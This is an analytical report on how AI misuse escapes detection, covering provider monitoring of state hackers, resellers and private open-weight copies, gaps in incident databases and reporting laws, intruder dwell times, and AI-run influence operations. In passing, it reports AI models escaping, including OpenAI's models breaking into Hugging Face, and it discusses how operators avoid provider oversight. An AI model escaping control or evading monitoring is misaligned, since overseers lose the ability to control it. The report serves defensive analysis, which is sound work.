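A single request is often weak evidence of misuse. Irregular argues that the useful evidence is in the sequence of requests, as a user examines more of a network, confirms weaknesses, gains deeper access and starts collecting data. The company runs simulated attacks for its customers, so it benefits if others accept this view, but Anthropic's account of how it caught the spies is consistent with it.

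Sign-up details, payment methods, network addresses and similarities in the instructions given to the AI may show that many seemingly unrelated accounts belong to one organisation. In one case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units. Anthropic can also ask users it suspects to prove their identity.

Governments and United Nations investigators have traditionally uncovered secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public records. AI providers often see an operation earlier than anyone else, because people use the models while preparing for it. Anthropic, for example, identified a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed.

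But a provider rarely sees the whole operation. Anthropic could not tell how far the rest of the Yemeni programme had progressed. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for conversation, images and suggested replies, so each company saw only its own part. Irregular makes the same point about state hackers and concludes that providers, governments and likely targets need to share what they find.

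Innocent and harmful work can also look alike. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning every such user would stop far more legitimate research than harm.

### What resold access and private copies take away

A wrongdoer can avoid some of this scrutiny without leaving the hosted model.

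| How the person gets the model | Can the provider read the requests? | Can it see who is responsible? | Can it cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own account | Usually | Partly, since people can lie | Yes, though they may return |
| A reseller or stolen key | Usually | It sees the reseller or the key's owner | Yes, though innocent users may lose access too |
| A private copy | No | No | No |

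Resellers mix many people's requests together. One that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Bans may not last. After Anthropic banned a platform that sold access to researchers in unsupported countries, its operator returned within days. When banned users return, the provider at least has another chance to notice them.

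Resale can also work against the person trying to hide. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to another model that it passed off as Claude, and stole its customers' login details. Anthropic also alleges that its competitors Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Some came from engineers working on a case-management system for Chinese police, who thought they were using DeepSeek when Anthropic, an American company, could read what they sent.

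When people run their own copy of a model, no provider is there to notice misuse. In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for an intelligence service that wanted to avoid needing court orders. The system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped further help with the design, but the intelligence service still has the system. The Yemeni group had also built simulation software that works without Claude by the time Anthropic banned the group.

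Open-weight models are now good enough to do much of the hacking recorded so far. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got about as far through a long simulated attack as Opus 4.5, which came out after Anthropic had caught the Chinese group. A state could probably repeat the group's campaign by running an open-weight model on its own suitable computers, where Anthropic would not see it.

How much a private copy would help depends partly on how long the operation lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider takes three weeks on average to catch a misuser and is equally likely to do so on any day. The last column uses the earlier formula, 1/(1 − *o*).

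| Length of operation | Chance the provider notices (*o*) | A private copy multiplies the chance of going unnoticed by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.01 |
| 34 hours | 7% | 1.07 |
| 30 days | 76% | 4 |
| 90 days | 99% | About 70 |

A private copy of a model hardly helps with quick break-ins, because they are over before most providers would react. It helps much more with a 90-day campaign if providers would eventually catch every misuser. The advantage is much smaller if providers would never catch some of them. If half of misusers fall into this group, a private copy only doubles the chance that a 90-day campaign goes unnoticed. Boko Haram's long use of hosted chatbots suggests that the group may be large.

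Some ways of catching people don't depend on a provider's records, so they would still work when attackers run private copies of models. The Commission detected an attack on its own systems, and Juelich learned about Boko Haram from people who had left it. As more attackers run their own models, victims, informants and defectors will supply a larger share of the evidence, usually later than providers would.

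### How much did AI matter?

The NCSC's findings are a good reason not to exaggerate the attacks of autumn 2026. Martin reports the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

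Anthropic largely agrees, reporting that the operations it disrupted relied on familiar kinds of attack and that none depended on an entirely new technique. This account is more credible because the company might have gained more attention by claiming that the attacks were new.

Some cases didn't fit the pattern of old weaknesses. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a security product. The French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented flaw in website software against at least four sites. These earlier cases don't contradict the NCSC, which was describing the recent wave of attacks with programs such as Artex. But they show that good practice may not stop every AI-assisted attacker, since nobody can install a fix for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

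Preventable attacks can still harm organisations that have not defended against them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. Suppose one organisation in 50 has such a weakness. An attacker who can examine 100 organisations a month will find two victims, and one who can examine 5,000 will find 100. The second attacker can do 50 times as much harm using the same techniques.

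The sceptical evidence therefore weakens forecasts of unstoppable attacks, but not forecasts of many more attacks. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. If the agency is right about the weaknesses, the number of victims over the next year or two will depend at least as much on how quickly organisations fix known problems as on how capable the next open-weight model is.

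## How much concealed harm goes unrecorded?

Nobody knows how much concealed harm goes unrecorded, because every list of incidents includes only harm that somebody noticed. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such harm "remains limited". Forecasters can partly correct for the missing cases, though some of the correction is guesswork.

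### What a flat or rising count can mean

The number of incidents on a list depends on how many happened and on how likely each one was to be detected:

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection.

In an invented example, a list grows by 30 incidents a month. The true monthly number could be 40 if each incident has a 75% chance of detection, or 3,000 if the chance is 1%. Trends in the list are just as ambiguous.

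| Situation | Incidents per month | Chance of detection | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| More harm, better hidden | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Same harm, better detection | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Less harm, better detection | 75 | 60% | 45 |

The number of incidents on the list stays the same if harm doubles while the chance of detection halves, and it rises by 50% if harm falls by a quarter while the chance of detection doubles.

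A case of AI misuse appears on a public list only if someone notices the harm, learns that AI was involved, and publishes the case. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 30% and 40%, only 6% of cases become public, so 60 published cases would imply about 1,000 in total. The count also rises when a company starts publishing reports on misuse or the press becomes more interested in AI, even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

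### What the public databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, and the site's advice is to submit when in doubt. Editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Most cases come from news coverage, so harm that no journalist hears about rarely appears in the database.

The database is growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries between May and July 2026. There were 101 between August and October 2025, then 108 and 109 in the next two three-month periods.

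Part of the latest increase came from a search by one editor, Atherton, who saw reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous three months. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it collects entries automatically. It scans news articles, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to label each event. In mid-September 2026 it had roughly 17,000 entries, but these included both incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might. A speech by China's minister of state security about foreign spies' use of AI counted as a hazard. So did news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow AI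 development, which appeared as two hazards on the same day.

We can't learn much about concealed harm from either total. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type. Of the 426 entries it classes as malicious use, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The other 97 include cyberattacks and propaganda. Fraud may really make up that much of malicious use, but it is also easier to discover. People usually notice when their money is gone, but they may not notice that a spy has copied a file, because the original is still there.

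### Why the newest months look too quiet

Even harm that eventually comes to light takes time to reach a list. The relation above therefore needs another term:

recorded so far = true number × chance of detection × share recorded by now.

Suppose 100 incidents happen every month and 30 of them eventually become known. The shares in this table are invented.

| Time since the month in question | Share recorded by now | Incidents on the list |
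|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 6 |
| 3 months | 50% | 15 |
| 6 months | 70% | 21 |
| 12 months | 90% | 27 |

Someone who plotted these numbers would see harm falling by more than three-quarters over a year in which nothing changed.

The AI Incident Database often records events months after they happen. Of the first 122 entries in the May–July batch, only 41 concern events from those three months, while 47 concern events from before 2026, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) therefore warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing.

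If the pattern of delays is stable, a forecaster can correct for it by dividing each month's count by the share normally recorded by then. For example, if 30 incidents occur and 20% are recorded within a month, dividing the six recorded incidents by 20% gives the correct total of 30. But the correction fails if concealment improves. If only 10% were recorded within a month, the count would be three, and a forecaster still dividing by 20% would estimate 15. The forecaster would wrongly conclude that harm had halved because incidents were taking longer to surface.

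### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of incidents.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the police know of 60 AI-assisted frauds, banks know of 40, and 12 frauds are on both lists. The banks know of 12 of the police's 60 cases, or 20%. If the banks know of 20% of all frauds, then their 40 cases are 20% of the total, which must be

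60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different frauds, so an estimated 200 − 88 = 112 are missing from both. Because only 12 frauds appear on both lists, chance makes the estimated total of 200 imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 120 to 265.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a fraud no more likely to be on the other. But banks pass cases to the police, and a conspicuous fraud is more likely to reach both lists than a quiet one. Both effects increase the overlap. If they raised it from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100, half the true number. The estimate can also be too high if the two lists specialise in different crimes and so overlap less. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 600. For AI misuse, shared sources are the more likely problem, so the method usually underestimates the total.

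The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would make a particularly poor pair because both depend on news reports. A better pair would be the misuse that AI companies find in their own records and the attacks that victims report to the police. Companies don't publish complete lists of the misuse they find, so nobody outside them can do the calculation yet.

Capture-recapture can't count harm that had no chance of appearing on either list, however good the lists are. If another 300 frauds were run on private copies of open-weight models and the victims never realised they had been cheated, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200. The method is therefore least useful for this kind of harm, which matters most to the forecast.

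### What companies must report

Laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents could provide better data. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state that has enacted one.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
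| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| If someone's life is in imminent danger | No separate deadline in the law | 24 hours | 24 hours |

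The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty covers incidents that lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights.

The American laws set a much higher threshold. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which closely follows California's law, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

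An official from California's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that those cases didn't trigger the law either. The public knows about OpenAI's case because the company and outside investigators chose to publish it.

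Most of the misuse that Anthropic has reported would probably fall outside the American laws too. There is no sign that the dating-app fraud injured anyone or cost its victims $1 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people approved each major step of the Chinese espionage campaign.

The laws may not cover some capable models at all. Kimi K2.5 was probably trained with too little computing to reach even the European threshold, although the Commission can designate smaller models. If Anthropic's Jared Kaplan counted training computing as the American laws do, most Claude models released in 2026 aren't frontier models under those laws either. California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, only encourages developers to report incidents involving models that aren't frontier models.

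All these duties also depend on what the developer knows. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so it never begins for harm the developer doesn't discover. Someone who misuses a private copy of an open-weight model has no duty to report the misuse, and the model's developer can't see it.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports that companies do file. California exempts them from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted. The state will publish anonymised totals each year, the first due in January 2027. New York's reports are also confidential, and its *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) schedules the first summary for 2028. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report could help other attackers or expose a victim. But researchers could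 not use anonymised totals to match incidents across lists, as capture-recapture requires.

California may require developers to report more. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new rules after the summer's incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the reporting threshold would help only with incidents that developers already know about.

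### How long intruders stay hidden

Cybersecurity has better records of concealment than AI misuse does. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, reports each year how long intruders went undetected, known as dwell time. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

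Intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how it got in. They may not know when it got in either, in which case the measured length of the intrusion is too short.

The overall median dwell time has fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to a trade-press article reposted by Fixed Intel. The growth of ransomware would lower the median even if defenders had not improved, because an attacker who demands money after a few days ends the dwell time. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have become ten times better at finding intruders.

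Last year's rise in median dwell time is also ambiguous. Mandiant attributes it largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Attackers may have become better at hiding, or investigators may have found more intrusions that began long ago. Finding old intrusions adds long dwell times to the data, so better detection can temporarily raise the median.

Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of all the cases Mandiant investigated, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases and attackers in 14%. The cases include only intrusions that somebody found, so these percentages don't measure how likely a victim is to notice an intruder.

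The figures mostly describe human attackers. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures are still a useful starting point for AI-assisted espionage, because an intruder who uses AI must hide from the same defenders.

### Secrets that lasted for years

Some state operations have stayed hidden for far longer.

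| Operation | Start | Discovery | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds intrusion | By September 2019 | December 2020 | At least 15 months | A security company investigating a breach of its own network |
| Volt Typhoon | By early 2019 in some networks | Publicly described in May 2023 | At least five years in some networks | Investigations by Microsoft and US agencies |
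| Soviet biological weapons programme, in breach of the treaty | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a company whose software thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed an update containing the intruders' code, though the intruders spied on far fewer. The security company FireEye found the code after noticing a suspicious device registered to an employee's account. If the intruders had left FireEye alone, the operation might have lasted much longer.

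The first published estimate of how long an operation stayed hidden is often too short. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that entered the networks of American infrastructure operators, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. Microsoft initially dated the group's activity to mid-2021, but in February 2024 US agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. SolarWinds' investigators also moved their start date back after finding signs of activity from January 2019.

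The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, at least 66 people died and the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, so the government could still deny the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described its work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

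These cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, which makes them poor evidence of how long a typical secret survives. They show only that states can sometimes keep a secret for years. Mandiant's data cover ordinary intrusions better but have the opposite bias, because they omit every operation that nobody has found. If six in ten espionage operations were never discovered, the median time to discovery for the rest could still be 122 days.

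The bias is worse for new technology because cases that stay hidden for a long time haven't yet come to light. Artex has been available only since July 2026, so no known intrusion using it can have gone undetected for more than about five months. If an intruder used it in August and stays hidden until 2028, that intrusion is missing from today's records. The first few years of data on AI-assisted espionage will therefore understate how long concealment lasts.

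AI could also make secrets last longer by reducing the number of people who know them. Tens of thousands worked in the Soviet programme, and one senior defector was enough to expose it. Suppose each insider has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a secret in any year. With 1,000 insiders, the chance that at least one reveals it is 63% a year, but with 10 it is 1%. An operation in which AI agents replace most of the staff would have fewer potential defectors, though it might leave more digital records for investigators.

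## How well do AI-run influence operations stay deniable?

Influence operations are the clearest case of deniability, because the message has to be visible but its source does not. Readers can take the source into account when a foreign government criticises Ukraine in its own name, but not when the same words appear to come from a local think tank.

AI can help an influence operation write its material, persuade readers, and run many false identities that nobody can link to each other or to a sponsor. It has clearly improved the writing and the persuasion. Deniability depends mostly on the false identities, and there is much less evidence about whether AI helps to run those.

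### Writing more propaganda

The best field evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from DCWeekly.org, which BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

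This was a before-and-after comparison of one site, so other changes, such as new staff, could explain part of the increase. It also did not measure how many people read the extra articles. The extra output did not keep the site's backers hidden.

### Persuading people in conversation

*Generative propaganda* dealt with articles, but a chatbot can also answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With training, a small open-weight model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an actor doesn't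 need a frontier model to persuade people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured this change against that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

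| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

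AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

A false persona that answers every message instantly with 300 words of statistics will not convince people that it is a neighbour, so it would probably have to give up most of the lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and one operator could run hundreds of them. The people in these experiments were also paid to take part, whereas a stranger online can ignore the message.

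### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not disclose that AI had written the comments. A person reviewed each comment before it was posted, according to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

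The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to someone who has changed their mind. The researchers' draft paper put the AI's success rate at three to six times that of humans, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The comparison is loose because the human commenters weren't a matched group and may have tried less hard.

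Dataconomy reports that nobody in the forum flagged the accounts during those four months. The experiment became known only because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. Reddit then banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

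This is the best public evidence that AI personas can pass for people in a setting where people read closely. But the operation was small, with about 15 comments a day, and a human checked every one. The accounts also had no political sponsor to trace, so the experiment tested whether readers would notice AI, not whether an investigator could find out who was funding the operation.

### Why more personas are harder to hide

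AI makes extra personas almost free, but, as with repeated break-ins, each one adds risk if its discovery would expose the rest. Suppose, for example, that each persona has a 1% chance of being discovered each month, independently of the others.

| Personas | Chance that someone discovers at least one within a month | If unconnected, personas lost in a year | If connected, average time until the whole operation is exposed |
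|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | About 1 | 10 months |
| 100 | 63% | About 11 | Under 2 months |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | About 114 | 1 month |

An operator can lose a tenth of its personas each year and carry on if they are unconnected, but if they share something traceable, it is better off with ten than with a thousand. A better language model makes each persona more convincing, which lowers its 1% chance of exposure, but the connections come mostly from how people run the operation. A hosted model can add another connection, because its provider may be able to see that one customer is writing for all the personas.

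How well fake accounts survive also depends on the platform. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that researchers tracking the campaign, Operation Overload, found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while X had done little.

### The warning about AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to run the personas as well. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like common sense by expressing it through many apparently independent people. Existing detection methods look for accounts that behave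 suspiciously alike, so they could miss a swarm whose accounts behave differently from one another.

Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to establish where content comes from. They compare AI-run operations with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back.

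But cost and speed may not have been the main problem in 2016. If most of the content went to the same 1% of users, ten times as much content would have reached mostly the same people. A swarm would do better only if its agents could win acceptance in new communities, and that part of the warning has the least evidence. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines cases in Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

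### How far exposed operations spread

Researchers can rarely tell whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, so they often measure how far it spread. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, proposed a six-category scale for this in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform |
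| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Few rose above Category One or Two, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In a typical case, a Chinese campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, and SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that it was rated Category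 One. The low rating is fairly credible because OpenAI depends on data centres and might have gained from portraying their opponents as dupes of a foreign campaign.

Higher-rated operations don't always have lasting success. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that by August 2025 the main X account of one of the operation's brands had 172 followers and no posts with more than four retweets.

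Two operations from October 2026 did much better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian one built around a think tank and an Iranian one built around invented journalists.

The Russian operators, whom OpenAI named Dark Clark, controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through a fictional director, Mia Clark. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators also spread forged documents and audio clips, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. In internal reports, they claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email instructing them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI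 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Bolivia's government had to deny a fake recording about cutting off water to La Paz. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first to receive that rating.

The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists to offer articles about the US–Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

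So the same people, using the same model, reached very different audiences depending on where they placed the material. OpenAI says that, across all 30 operations, those that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. It also says that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

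### What gave the operators away

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Because the reports discussed pay scales, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the operators were running the research centre, not merely watching it. Without those reports, the centre's staff could have truthfully told journalists that they knew of no Russian connection.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar mistake. People in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI uncovered the institute while investigating AI-written social media posts. Of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian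 and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three. The institute's website had existed for about 18 months.

In both cases, using a hosted model helped expose an operation that otherwise depended little on AI. Operators who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would not have given OpenAI these records, but they could still have given themselves away by copying articles carelessly or leaving a Russian word in a German story.

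The operations also kept some deniability after they were exposed. OpenAI said the accounts came from Russia and Iran, but it did not name a government agency behind either October operation. It found signs of a link between Dark Clark and Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of the Wagner Group's late leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. It thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but it could not identify the company or its customer.

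Exposure does not always end an influence operation. Anthropic exposed one in 2025, and OpenAI later linked it to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before. The actor had moved to another company's model.

### Companies that sell influence

Hiring a company adds deniability for a sponsor, because investigators who identify the company still have to show who paid it. The data-centre campaign seems to have been run this way. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked bots used ChatGPT to attack US data centers* quotes OpenAI's view that the campaign's operators probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company.

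The most detailed inside information about such a company comes from 399 pages of documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found the documents, and The New York Times first reported on them in August 2025. GoLaxy publicly offers to collect data and analyse public sentiment, but in the documents it claims that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government by aiming material at individual internet users, according to the Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

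GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, according to DiMolfetta in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*. The Vanderbilt researchers also say the company ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Defense One (2025), the documents point to work with Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls GoLaxy.

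The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but weaker evidence that the product worked, because companies have an incentive to exaggerate to customers. The leak also shows that hired firms are vulnerable to exposure, because they keep written records and employ people who can leak them.

GoLaxy is part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes a Chinese system in which for-profit firms have become essential to censorship, surveillance and propaganda. AI is also making it cheaper to start such a firm. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, says the lower cost lets "a lot more firms" offer these services. A small state or a rich individual could therefore buy a covert campaign without knowing how to run one.

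### The November 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections showed how quickly a fake video can spread. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Several outside research teams, including the social-network analysis company Graphika, traced the video to Storm-1516. This group, which has ties to Russia, had made a similar false accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election.

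Graphika made the connection within a day, according to Shalev (2026) in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, a partisan newsletter. The newsletter puts the video's total at more than 1.3 million views. If that total and the first-day count are both right, about two-thirds of the views came in that first day, so the video needed to stay deniable for only a few hours to reach most of its audience.

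Researchers and members of Congress found other operations. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts imitating real news outlets, tactics that the researchers NPR consulted considered familiar. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, blamed Russia for a campaign against congressional candidates. China and Iran were also active, according to Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026). US officials worried that foreign operators would use AI to plan whole campaigns, but it was unclear whether anyone was doing so for the midterms.

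By the eve of the vote, Shalev could find no statement naming Russia from the FBI, the director of national intelligence or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, CISA and the State Department had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence with private companies. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) found that cooperation with states and industry was weakening before the vote. A sponsor can deny a private company's finding more easily than a formal government accusation, so deniability can increase even if the operation does not improve.

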